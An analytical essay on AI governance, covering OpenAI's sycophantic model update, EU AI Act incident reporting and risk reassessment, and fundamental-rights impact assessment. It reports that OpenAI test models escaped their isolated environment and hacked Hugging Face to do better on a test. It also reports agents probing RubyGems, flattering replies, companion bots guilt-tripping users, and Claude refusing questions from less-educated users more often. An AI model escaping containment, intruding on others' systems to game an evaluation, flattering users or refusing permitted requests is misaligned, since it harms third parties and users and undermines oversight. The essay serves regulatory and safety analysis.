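Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the expert testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

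OpenAI had used people's approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked, so the results were less independent than they looked. People often enjoy sycophancy, so a trial based on which reply they prefer can give a sycophantic model a high score. OpenAI's trial could have detected the problem if graders had also checked how often each version challenged a harmful plan.

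OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had led it to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was fast for a product of this size, partly because users could see the flattery. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at asking which medicines people take, few users would have noticed over a weekend.

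Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and agreed to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even minor updates and their known limitations. These changes address the mistakes OpenAI identified, but they may not solve the underlying problem. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

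The Code, which came out a few months later, requires a provider to reassess a model before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the earlier case for its safety. That rule might not have stopped this update, because OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle. Since providers can misjudge which updates matter, they should run at least a short set of behavioural tests on each one. The Code allows for something similar, with lighter evaluations at points the provider chooses in advance.

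### The Hugging Face incident

Monitoring that begins at release would have come too late for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The platform announced on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment it considered highly isolated. According to TechCentral.ie, the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them do well on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that only OpenAI used.

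Within days, executives at other AI companies called for more detail (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published a technical report in August. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company had seen models leaving their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, that OpenAI missed several warning signs. Wei and Heim would count these as near misses, and acting on them might have prevented the intrusion.

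OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that it had not reported another. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. It has since introduced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. That threshold would matter less if companies also had to report near misses, perhaps in a monthly summary.

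Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply before then. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that other lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing, which may complicate the Commission's efforts to question the companies about such incidents.

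*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers a company's internal use of its own models. One argument that it does is that the Act applies to systems a provider puts into service as well as those it sells. On the other side, the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before release. The second exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but a company whose model escapes by accident can argue that it never meant to test the model in those conditions.

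The gap could last for months or become permanent. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and a company may never release a model that it uses for its own research. The Code goes further than the Act's clearest duties by requiring signatories to track and report incidents over a model's whole life, including development. California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

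One good reason to regulate research lightly is that companies would run fewer safety tests if every experiment needed a full risk report. But the danger to Hugging Face depended on what the model could do and what safeguards separated it from other people's computers, not on whether OpenAI had customers for it. Legislators could therefore require checks before a company gives a highly capable model the ability to act on a network or lets many employees use it, whichever comes first. The Act already has one early requirement, since a provider may have to notify the Commission before training begins.

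### When to reassess, restrict or withdraw

The Code's grounds for updating a model's risk assessment include further training, new tools, more computation per answer, a material change in how people use the model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved another company's similar model. A provider must also update the assessment of each of its most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it is about as safe as an earlier one.

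If the risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the provider must take the same steps as before a release and, where necessary, withdraw or recall the model. The Code does not specify how much evidence each step needs, and demanding the same amount for all of them would be a mistake.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an update causes 50 extra hospital admissions a week, and finding out will take two weeks. Waiting would lead to an expected 0.3 × 50 × 2 = 30 extra admissions. If the previous version is almost as good, the provider should restore it immediately, even though the update is probably harmless. But if the only alternative is to switch off a chatbot that prevents 40 admissions a week by sending people to a doctor in time, two weeks without it would lead to 80 extra admissions. In that case, the provider should keep it running and restrict the suspect part, for example by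 having the chatbot refer questions about medicines to a pharmacist.

| What the provider learns | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| An update or new tool will materially change the model | Reassess before releasing the change |
| People use the model in a new way, or a near miss occurs | Reassess with the new evidence |
| Serious harm is plausible, and a safer version or setting exists | Restore or restrict while investigating |
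| Severe harm is likely, and no safeguard makes the risk acceptable | Withdraw |

Harm that could spread or could not be undone justifies acting on weaker evidence. A model that may be helping someone start an epidemic should be taken offline on a credible suspicion, because proof might not come until the first people fall ill.

Since 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI's confirmation, the Commission has also been able to demand access to models and order recalls, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A provider can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Developers of open-weight models therefore need stronger evidence of safety before releasing the weights. They could first offer a model through their own servers for a few months, while they can still withdraw it.

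## How should impacts on human rights be weighed?

A provider deciding whether to withdraw a faulty update can compare the hospital admissions each choice would cause. Impacts on rights are harder to compare this way. A police force can't justify torturing one suspect by showing that it prevented ten burglaries, and an employer who rejects a woman because of her sex can't make up for it by hiring two other people sooner. Risk scores set harms against benefits, so whoever uses one has to know which trade-offs the law allows.

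### Limits on trading

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows no exceptions to a few rights, such as the prohibitions of torture and slavery. Governments may limit most of the others, including privacy and freedom of expression, but only if the limit has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate. To test proportionality, courts usually ask whether the measure can achieve a legitimate aim, whether a less intrusive measure would achieve it equally well, and whether the harm to the right is excessive compared with the benefit.

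Only the question about excessive harm resembles weighing harms against benefits, and a court asks it only if the measure has passed the other tests. Suppose a city wants to scan every shopper's face to catch pickpockets. In a risk score, a large enough fall in theft could outweigh the loss of privacy, but a court would reject the plan, however much theft it prevented, if ordinary patrols worked just as well.

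The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Companies encounter most of these rights through ordinary legislation, such as equality law. The AI Act adds another route by requiring providers to manage risks to fundamental rights. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act*, 2026), the legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac argues that the Act may be creating a "human rights risk-based approach" out of product-safety law and human rights law. These are hard to combine because a toaster can be acceptably safe even if it will give a few people a shock, but a person who suffers unlawful discrimination has a claim even if the system treats everyone else fairly.

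In 2021, before the European Commission published its proposal, the digital rights group Access Now called on the EU to base AI regulation on rights instead of risk. It argued that rights are not negotiable and that companies must respect them whatever level of risk they assign to their products. The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave made a related point about data protection law in 2022. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes Yeung and Bygrave as understanding fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. On that view, measuring how much a right is worth is a contradiction.

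This objection is strong against letting a risk score decide what is lawful, but much weaker against using risk to decide which systems to inspect first. An authority with 50 inspectors and 5,000 AI systems to supervise can't inspect them all at once, and it protects more people if it starts with the systems that could do the gravest harm.

### Severity before probability

Gasiola and colleagues think that risk scores and rights are compatible if legislators combine them in the right order. They interpret the AI Act as a two-step balance. Legislators first weigh the potential harm to rights against the system's purpose. For example, the Act bans software that infers employees' emotions at work but allows the same intrusion for medical or safety reasons. Legislators then compare how far a rule would reduce the remaining risk with what it would cost providers, deployers and regulators. Depending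 on the result, they ban the system, impose requirements or leave it alone.

Multiplying probability by severity, which the Act's definition of risk permits but does not require, can rank a trivial harm above a serious one. Suppose a regulator scores the severity of a wrongful arrest at 1,000 and that of an irritating advertisement at 1. A police system that causes a wrongful arrest in one of every 10,000 uses has an expected harm of 0.1 per use. An advertising system that irritates someone in one of every five uses has an expected harm of 0.2 per use, so the regulator would supervise it more strictly than the police system.

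Gasiola and colleagues recommend a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator sorts systems by how grave the harm could be and estimates probabilities only for those above a threshold. That would include the police system but not the advertising system. In their reading, the Act already follows this order. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using live biometric scanning to identify people in public places, and the ban applies without anyone calculating the probability of harm. The list of high-risk uses likewise contains only uses that could seriously affect people. Probability is considered afterwards, when a provider argues that its particular product poses no significant risk.

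The approach does not fully satisfy the rights-first objection. Gasiola and colleagues accept that harm to the recognised core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, which matches the Charter's protection of the essence of each right. But they also accept that a very low probability of such harm could move a system from the banned category to the regulated one. Whether that is a defect depends on how the harm arises. Any service that stores letters or messages has some chance of exposing them by accident, and a law that ignored probability would have to ban all such services. But a system that scans every face in a square intrudes on everyone there by design, so the intrusion is certain and the allowance for low probability does not apply.

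The costs in the second step are also open to dispute. Human rights law gives some weight to a company's costs, because the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. It gives no such weight to a regulator's workload, which is a reason to simplify a rule but a weak reason to leave people unprotected.

### Risk hacking

Providers and deployers benefit from a low risk rating, and the AI Act lets them do much of the rating themselves. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which a company chooses the interpretation of risk that gives the most convenient answer.

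Suppose a chatbot reveals one user's private details to another in one of every 100,000 conversations. A provider that checks only 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding no leaks. If it then treats the observed frequency as the probability and multiplies it by severity, it will report a risk of zero, so the provider that tests least can report the lowest risk. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no leaks in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a leak in up to 0.3% of conversations, which is 300 times the true rate.

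The provider can also report the 0.001% chance of a leak in one conversation instead of the chance of at least one leak in a year, which is close to 100% for a popular product. Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest requiring companies to report estimates under several interpretations, which would make it harder to obscure a risk by choosing the most favorable one.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has similar concerns about the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. FRA (2025) wants authorities to apply this "filter" narrowly and monitor how companies use it. According to Frassinelli (2025), the agency also recommends that independent bodies with enough money and expertise in fundamental rights oversee self-assessment. Without such oversight, companies might use a more precise method only to justify their decisions in more detail.

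### What makes a harm severe

A severity-first approach needs a way to judge severity. The most widely used method comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, severity depends on the harm's scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects), and how far it can be put right.

A harm can be severe without affecting many people. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that a local charity uses to tell survivors of domestic violence about their rights and available shelters. The guide rates the number of people affected as small. But if the chatbot told a violent husband which shelter his wife had gone to, he might kill her, and that harm would be irreversible. A streaming service that exposed ten million people's favourite films would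 affect far more people but do most of them little harm.

Valuing impacts in money is a poor substitute for these criteria. In 2021 the Commission concluded that it could not express the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights in money. Courts sometimes put a price on a breach. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data outside the EU. But that sum compensated one person for one transfer, and nobody could use it to estimate the value of living without surveillance. Some privacy harms also consist of what people stop doing, such as looking up an illness, and leave no record to price.

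Harms are easier to rank than to measure numerically. Most people can agree that revealing the shelter is worse than revealing the films without agreeing how many times worse. Several methods therefore use a few ordered levels, such as low, medium, high and very high.

The Guiding Principles also call on a company that cannot deal with every harm at once to start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable. This order can differ from one based on how much harm each precaution prevents per euro. According to the official commentary, a company also cannot offset a failure to respect rights in one part of its business by doing good in another. For example, a chatbot's excellent medical advice would not excuse its provider for leaking medical conversations.

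### The Council of Europe's method

HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, approved it in February 2025 and added detailed lists of risk factors a year later. One of its examples is a chatbot that a town's housing office uses to answer tenants' questions about rent arrears, eviction notices and complaints. The office could assess the chatbot in four stages.

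1. The staff study the context. They record what the chatbot is for, whom it affects and what could make harm more likely, such as a history of discrimination in local housing or training data that omits recent changes in the law. They then list the rights at stake and make a first estimate of the severity and probability of each harm.
2. They consult the people affected, and make a particular effort to reach tenants who are most at risk or have the least influence over the project. They also consider how their own backgrounds may limit what they notice. An official who has never faced eviction may not think of asking how a tenant without a computer would use the chatbot.
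3. They work out how each harm could happen and rate its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, for example, a tenant could lose her home. They also consider what happens when other offices use similar systems.
4. They plan what to do about each harm, and prefer avoiding it to reducing it, reducing it to restoring the tenant's position, and restoring her position to paying compensation.

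The office could avoid the harm of a wrong appeal deadline by having the chatbot direct tenants to the date printed on their eviction notice. It could reduce the harm by checking every date the chatbot gives against the case file. If a tenant still missed the deadline, the office could reopen her appeal, and it would pay compensation only if that was impossible. The office would repeat the assessment when the chatbot, the law or the tenants' situation changed.

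The office may not have to complete all four stages. At the end of the first, the staff answer HUDERIA's "zero questions", which include whether an existing process would solve the problem better and whether the office has enough people and money to control the risks. If the harms are insignificant or unlikely, the staff can end the assessment there. They can also abandon the project because it is incompatible with human rights. Although HUDERIA includes a comparison of risks and benefits, a project can fail on these grounds even if its benefits outweigh its risks.

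HUDERIA's weakness is that it lets assessors decide how to combine their ratings, whether with numbers, a matrix or a written judgement. This flexibility helps a small town without a statistician, but it also means that two assessors can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and that a company under pressure to launch a product can choose the most convenient method.

### One level for each right

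Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, is stricter about combining ratings. His note *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) sets out a method for researchers who apply for EU funding to work with AI. He wrote it for the Commission's research department, but it is not official EU guidance.

The assessor first describes the system and identifies which rights it could affect. For each right, the assessor rates as low, medium, high or very high how probable the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be and how hard it would be to reverse. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) describes a version in which one matrix combines probability and reach into a level of likelihood, and another combines gravity and difficulty of reversal into a level of severity. A final matrix combines likelihood and severity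 into one level for that right. The assessor then plans safeguards and rates the right again to see what risk remains.

Under this method, the assessor rates the impact on each right separately and never combines the levels into a total. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note does not allow numerical scores or averages across rights. If two rights conflict, the assessor weighs them against each other only after rating both.

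The reason becomes clear if we break the rule. Let the levels run from 1 for low to 4 for very high, and suppose a system has a very high impact on one right and a low impact on five others. Its levels are 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the average is

(4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 1.5.

This is halfway between low and medium, so a manager who saw only the average would probably approve the system. A system with levels 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average but no grave impact. The company could also lower the first system's average to about 1.2, without making anyone safer, by adding ten more rights to the assessment that the system hardly affects.

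Reporting only the highest level would prevent this trick, but it would also hide the difference between a system that gravely affects one right and one that gravely affects six. Mantelero's method keeps the level for each right, which is less convenient for a manager who wants a single number but shows much more clearly what needs fixing.

Mantelero's method also differs from the UN principles by counting the number of people affected towards likelihood rather than severity. A grave harm to one woman in a shelter therefore keeps its full severity however few people use the chatbot, which suits a severity-first approach better. However, the final matrix could still give a grave but unlikely harm a moderate level.

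Many organisations already assess how their use of personal data affects people, as EU data protection law requires for high-risk processing. Mantelero finds that in practice these assessments pay little attention to rights other than data protection. A recruitment product could handle CVs securely and with a proper legal basis but still reject women unfairly.

Practical tools are beginning to appear, such as a free program that the data protection authority of Catalonia released in October 2026. It rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Such a program can prevent assessors from skipping a right or averaging the results, but they must still judge whether the loss of a job interview is a high or a very high impact.

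### Who has to assess rights?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It applies only to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those that manage critical infrastructure.

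The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must also identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, explain how people will oversee the system, and state what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority. Karathanasis (2026) notes in *The FRIA in EU AI Act* that the fundamental rights impact assessment survived industry pressure to abolish it when the EU revised the Act in 2026.

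On 16 November 2026, the European Commission released a draft questionnaire for assessing impacts on fundamental rights (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The AI Office wrote it with help from the Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the public can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also wants deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will guide them through the questions. The duty to carry out the assessment starts on 2 December 2027, following the EU's delay to the high-risk rules.

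A common template will make assessments easier to compare and harder to manipulate, but it could also encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the exercise to a checklist strong and dangerous. The Commission could use its tests to check for this, for example by giving two teams the same system and seeing whether they identify the same harms.

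The greater problem is that the duty covers few organisations. In the recruitment example, a public hospital that used the assistant to hire nurses would have to write an assessment, but a supermarket chain that used it to reject a hundred times as many applicants would not, unless it provided a public service. A clinic could also be exempt if its diagnostic chatbot was high-risk only because it was a medical device. Article 27 does not apply to the company that trained the underlying model, because that company is not a deployer.

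The provider of a high-risk system must consider risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, argues that this duty excludes risks from the underlying model because redesigning the product does not change the model. That goes too far, since the firm building the product can compensate for some of the model's faults, for instance by hiding career breaks from it, or choose a different model. But CDT is right that the firm may know little about these faults. The draft Code of Practice required model providers to document how they looked for bias, but not to share this documentation with the firms that build on their models.

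### The dispute over the Code of Practice

Model providers could fill some of this gap through the Code of Practice, but signatories have to assess discrimination and privacy risks in full only if they conclude that these risks are systemic. By contrast, they must always assess the four risks described earlier, such as large-scale cyberattacks.

The dispute over this list peaked in March 2025, when the third draft put risks to fundamental rights in an appendix of optional risks. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a letter to the Commission from groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights organisation 5Rights, objected that investigating these risks would no longer be a duty. The appendix also covered child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. The lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act also protested in writing.

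Providers define unacceptable levels of risk only for the risks they have selected. Under the draft, outside evaluators only had to examine those risks, not look for others that the provider had wrongly left out. If a provider had not selected discrimination as a risk, even an excellent independent assessment could therefore omit it.

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. The drafters' main legal argument was that discrimination and leaks of personal data fall outside this definition because small models cause them too. The signatories replied that the definition explicitly includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and that a model's reach can make its effects significant. The definition does list harm to rights among the effects that can make a risk significant, but it also requires a connection with advanced capabilities. The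 drafters' interpretation therefore fits the wording better, even if it protects people less.

Still, some risks to rights may be connected to how capable a model is. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against people who used it. The shared errors that Kim and colleagues found in more accurate models also suggest such a connection.

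The drafters also argued that other laws deal with these risks better. This is partly true, because equality law and data protection law apply whether or not anyone calls a risk systemic. But equality law mostly helps people who know that someone has treated them unfairly, and data protection authorities are still working out how their rules apply to trained models. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks to rights does not cover models that are not attached to a very large platform or search engine.

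Another argument was that companies would find the Code easier to follow if it resembled their existing safety frameworks. The signatories answered that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A law that takes existing practice as its standard cannot correct the omissions in that practice.

Measurability is probably a better reason for a short list, but it is a weak reason to leave out discrimination and privacy. Testers can check whether a model writes working malicious software, and a provider can define a level of success that it won't accept. A limit on restricting freedom of expression is harder to set, because people disagree about what counts as a restriction. But a provider can test for discrimination by submitting CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and for privacy violations by counting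 how often a model reproduces a real person's phone number from its training data. These tests are at least as well defined as those for loss of control, which every signatory has to assess.

The final Code partly addressed the objections by requiring signatories to search for other systemic risks. But each provider still decides which of those risks to assess in full, and it saves money when it finds none. The AI Office could reduce the temptation to overlook risks by asking each signatory to explain in its report why it did or did not treat discrimination and privacy as systemic risks. The explanation would take a few pages, and the Office could compare it with what other providers found in similar models.

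### Assessing one chatbot

A hypothetical general-purpose chatbot has 40 million users in the EU, slightly below the threshold for the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties. The provider's terms exclude all high-risk uses, so no one has to write an Article 27 assessment, but the provider decides to assess the chatbot's effects on rights anyway.

Nobody could list every use of a general-purpose model, so an assessor first has to decide which ones to consider. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with broad scenarios and dividing them into more specific ones. "Health" might lead to questions about medicines, and then to a teenager who asks about contraception on a shared family account. They point out that the most capable general-purpose models need more scenarios than any single high-risk system,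 because these models can serve all the same uses and many others.

The provider might arrive at the following levels, which are invented for illustration.

| Right | Harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A stranger reads a user's conversation about an illness | Medium | Very high |
| Expression | The chatbot refuses lawful questions about a protest | High | Medium |
| Equality | People who write in a regional dialect get worse advice | High | High |
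| Remedy | A man cannot get a false accusation against him corrected | Low | Very high |

A provider that started with the most frequent problems would work on refusals and dialects. If it put severity first, it would start with leaked conversations and false accusations, which are rarer but can ruin someone's life.

The best way to protect privacy against leaks is to store less, but the provider also wants to find users who are planning attacks, which requires somebody to read conversations. The classifier in an earlier example caught 95 dangerous conversations a month and wrongly flagged about 100,000 harmless ones. If a second automated check could remove 99% of the false alarms and keep all 95 dangerous conversations, staff would need to read only about 1,000 harmless ones. Reading the other 99,000 would then fail the test of proportionality, because a less intrusive measure would work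 just as well.

If the second check missed five of the 95, the answer would be less obvious, because the provider would have to judge whether finding five more dangerous conversations a month justified reading 99,000 private ones. It might for threats of mass murder, but it would not for threats to vandalise a bus shelter. The test does not settle that choice, but it makes the choice clear enough to debate. Companies face similar questions under data protection law when they rely on their own legitimate interests to process personal data.

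Freedom of expression can conflict with other people's rights. The simplest way to prevent false accusations is to refuse every question about a named person, but then users couldn't ask about a mayor's voting record. Ferrigno and colleagues would resolve such conflicts by judging proportionality within each scenario and letting new facts override the general rule. The chatbot might answer questions about how officials do their jobs but decline to discuss the alleged crimes of private individuals unless a reliable source reports that a court has convicted them. This restricts expression less than a complete ban on names and still protects most of the people at risk.

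To check whether the system treats users equally, the provider can ask it the same questions in standard language and in several dialects, then compare the advice. An average across all users could hide a serious problem for a small group, just as an average across rights can hide a grave impact on one of them.

Providers are most likely to overlook the right to a remedy, because the victim may not be a customer. The Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to the murder of children could have suffered the same harm without opening an account. A complaint button inside the chatbot would not help someone without an account, so the provider needs a public address where anyone can report a falsehood and get an answer from a person. Correcting the falsehood is also difficult, because retraining a model for one complaint is impractical and a filter on the man's name would block answers about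 everyone who shares it. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some important decisions based on high-risk systems, but not of what a general chatbot writes about them.

Better remedies would also reduce the severity of the other harms, because severity depends partly on how easily someone can put a harm right. If a user can appeal against a refusal and get an answer within an hour, the loss to free expression is small. No similar remedy exists for a leaked conversation, because nobody can make a stranger forget what they have read. The provider should therefore put most of its effort into preventing leaks, and can rely more on a good appeals system for refusals.

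If a town hall later used this chatbot to help decide who receives social benefits, the town would need its own Article 27 assessment. The town could describe its procedures and the residents affected, but only the provider would know how often the chatbot leaks conversations or misunderstands a dialect. If the provider had already written an assessment, it would give the town most of the information it needed. Without one, officials would have to guess, or test a product that they didn't build and whose terms forbid their intended use.

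## How should harms to vulnerable groups be weighed?

A chatbot that gives worse advice to people who write in a regional dialect does little harm if they want a recipe, but it may do great harm to a dialect speaker who asks whether her chest pain is an emergency, especially if she has no doctor to call. Whether she is vulnerable therefore depends on her situation as well as her group.

### What makes someone vulnerable

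People are vulnerable when their age, health, status or situation makes them more likely to suffer harm, or less able to avoid or repair it. Group membership is only a rough guide to vulnerability. A deaf lawyer has no difficulty with a written chatbot, but she can't use a benefits office that has replaced its staff with a voice assistant. The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed in 2009 that we think of vulnerability as layers that circumstances add and remove. A healthy, well-paid engineer wouldn't be on any list of protected groups, but he may acquire a layer of vulnerability in the month after his wife dies.

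A product can also add to its users' vulnerability, and might make someone vulnerable who was not when she started using it. In a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so lonely people may have used it more. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard found more direct evidence of design that encourages dependence. They examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular companion apps said goodbye, and in roughly 40% the chatbot's reply discouraged them from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty.

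Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, whether or not the provider intended this. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans exclude loneliness, because anyone may experience it, and leave such cases to the separate ban on manipulative techniques. A lonely man of 50 who becomes dependent on a companion app therefore has weaker protection than a child, even if the app uses the same techniques on both.

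### What an average hides

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 1% of questions. That could mean 1% for everyone, or it could mean 0.5% for 95% of users and 10.5% for the other 5%:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%.

If a million people ask one question each, the larger group gets 4,750 wrong answers and the smaller group, one-twentieth of the users, gets 5,250, more than half the total. The average error rate can fall while the smaller group does worse. If an update cuts the larger group's error rate from 0.5% to 0.3% and raises the smaller group's from 10.5% to 13%, the average falls from 1% to about 0.94%.

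A random sample does little to reveal the problem. Among 1,000 conversations, a tester would expect about ten errors, five from each group, and would notice nothing odd unless someone had recorded each user's group. Estimating the smaller group's error rate to within two percentage points takes about 900 of its conversations. The tester would have to draw 18,000 conversations at random to get that many, so recruiting people from the group is much cheaper.

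Identifying members of a vulnerable group may require data on ethnicity or health, which EU law strictly protects. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relaxed the restrictions in July. Previously, the AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias. Now providers and deployers of other systems and models may also do so if no other data would work, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The law creates no duty to look for bias, so a provider can leave its error rate for dialect speakers unmeasured unless another rule requires the test.

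### Four rules for choosing

Once a provider knows the rates, it must decide what to do about them. Suppose it has three versions of the chatbot to choose from. Version A spends the whole training budget on the typical user. Version B spends part of it on the smaller group. Version C uses a simpler model that is equally mediocre for everyone.

| Version | Error rate for 95% of users | Error rate for the other 5% | Average | Wrong answers per million |
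|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 10.5% | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| B | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.29% | 12,900 |
| C | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25,000 |

A is best when judged by the average. Supporters of this rule can say that it counts every person's wrong answer equally and produces the fewest wrong answers. However, it counts errors rather than harm. If a wrong answer does twice as much damage in the smaller group, perhaps because its members cannot afford a second opinion, A causes 15,250 units of harm and B causes 14,400. Someone who cares only about total harm should then choose B.

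Another rule sets a limit for the worst-off group, such as an error rate of no more than 4%. That excludes A, and the provider can then choose B, which has the better average of the remaining two. A stricter variant would require the version with the lowest error rate for the worst-off group, which is C. Few people in either group would vote for C, since it gives the smaller group 250 fewer wrong answers but everyone else 12,350 more.

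A provider could instead give extra weight to harms that fall on people who are already worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the priority view, which holds that benefiting people matters more morally the worse off they are. In the example, B beats A if an error in the smaller group counts for more than about 1.8 errors elsewhere, while C beats B only if it counts for more than 49. So people who disagree about the exact weight could still agree on B. Adding weight risks counting the same disadvantage twice. If the provider has already scored an error as more severe because the victim is poor, it should say that any further weight for poverty rests on a moral judgement.

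The last rule is to guarantee each person a minimum level of protection. A provider can't promise that nobody will get a wrong answer, but it can promise that the chatbot will give anyone who mentions chest pain the right emergency number in their own language, and that anyone the chatbot harms can reach a human. The rule excludes any version without these protections, but it doesn't determine whether to choose A or B.

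Its great advantage is that nobody has to define the groups. Limits set by group depend heavily on how the groups are defined. The 5% with an error rate of 10.5% might include 4% whose rate is 8% and another 1%, say elderly dialect speakers, whose rate is 20.5%. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million combinations, and no provider could test them all.

A sensible regulator would apply several of these rules in order. It would first require guarantees against the gravest harms, then limit error rates for groups it has reason to worry about, and then use a weighted total to choose among the versions that pass. It could rely on the average alone for low-stakes uses, such as suggesting recipes.

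### Evidence of unequal performance

In the best-known study of dialect, published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues asked language models to judge the writers of texts in African American English and standard American English. In hypothetical murder trials, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models produce more positive statements about Black people when race was mentioned, but it had not removed the bias against the dialect. The newest model tested was GPT-4, which is now very old, but in 2025 Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found a similar bias against speakers of German dialects in more recent models. This bias was stronger when the researchers stated that a person spoke a dialect than when the dialect was evident only from the text.

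Models can also answer some people less accurately. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) added short invented biographies before test questions. Three models of the time did worse when the biography described someone with little formal education or poor English, and worst when it described both. Claude also refused to answer less educated users more often. It refused about 11% of questions when those users were also non-native speakers, compared with under 4% without a biography. The paper suggests that training on human preferences may be partly responsible, if raters reward replies that match what they expect such users to want. Real users seldom provide a biography, but chatbots with memory now collect much of the same information over months of conversation.

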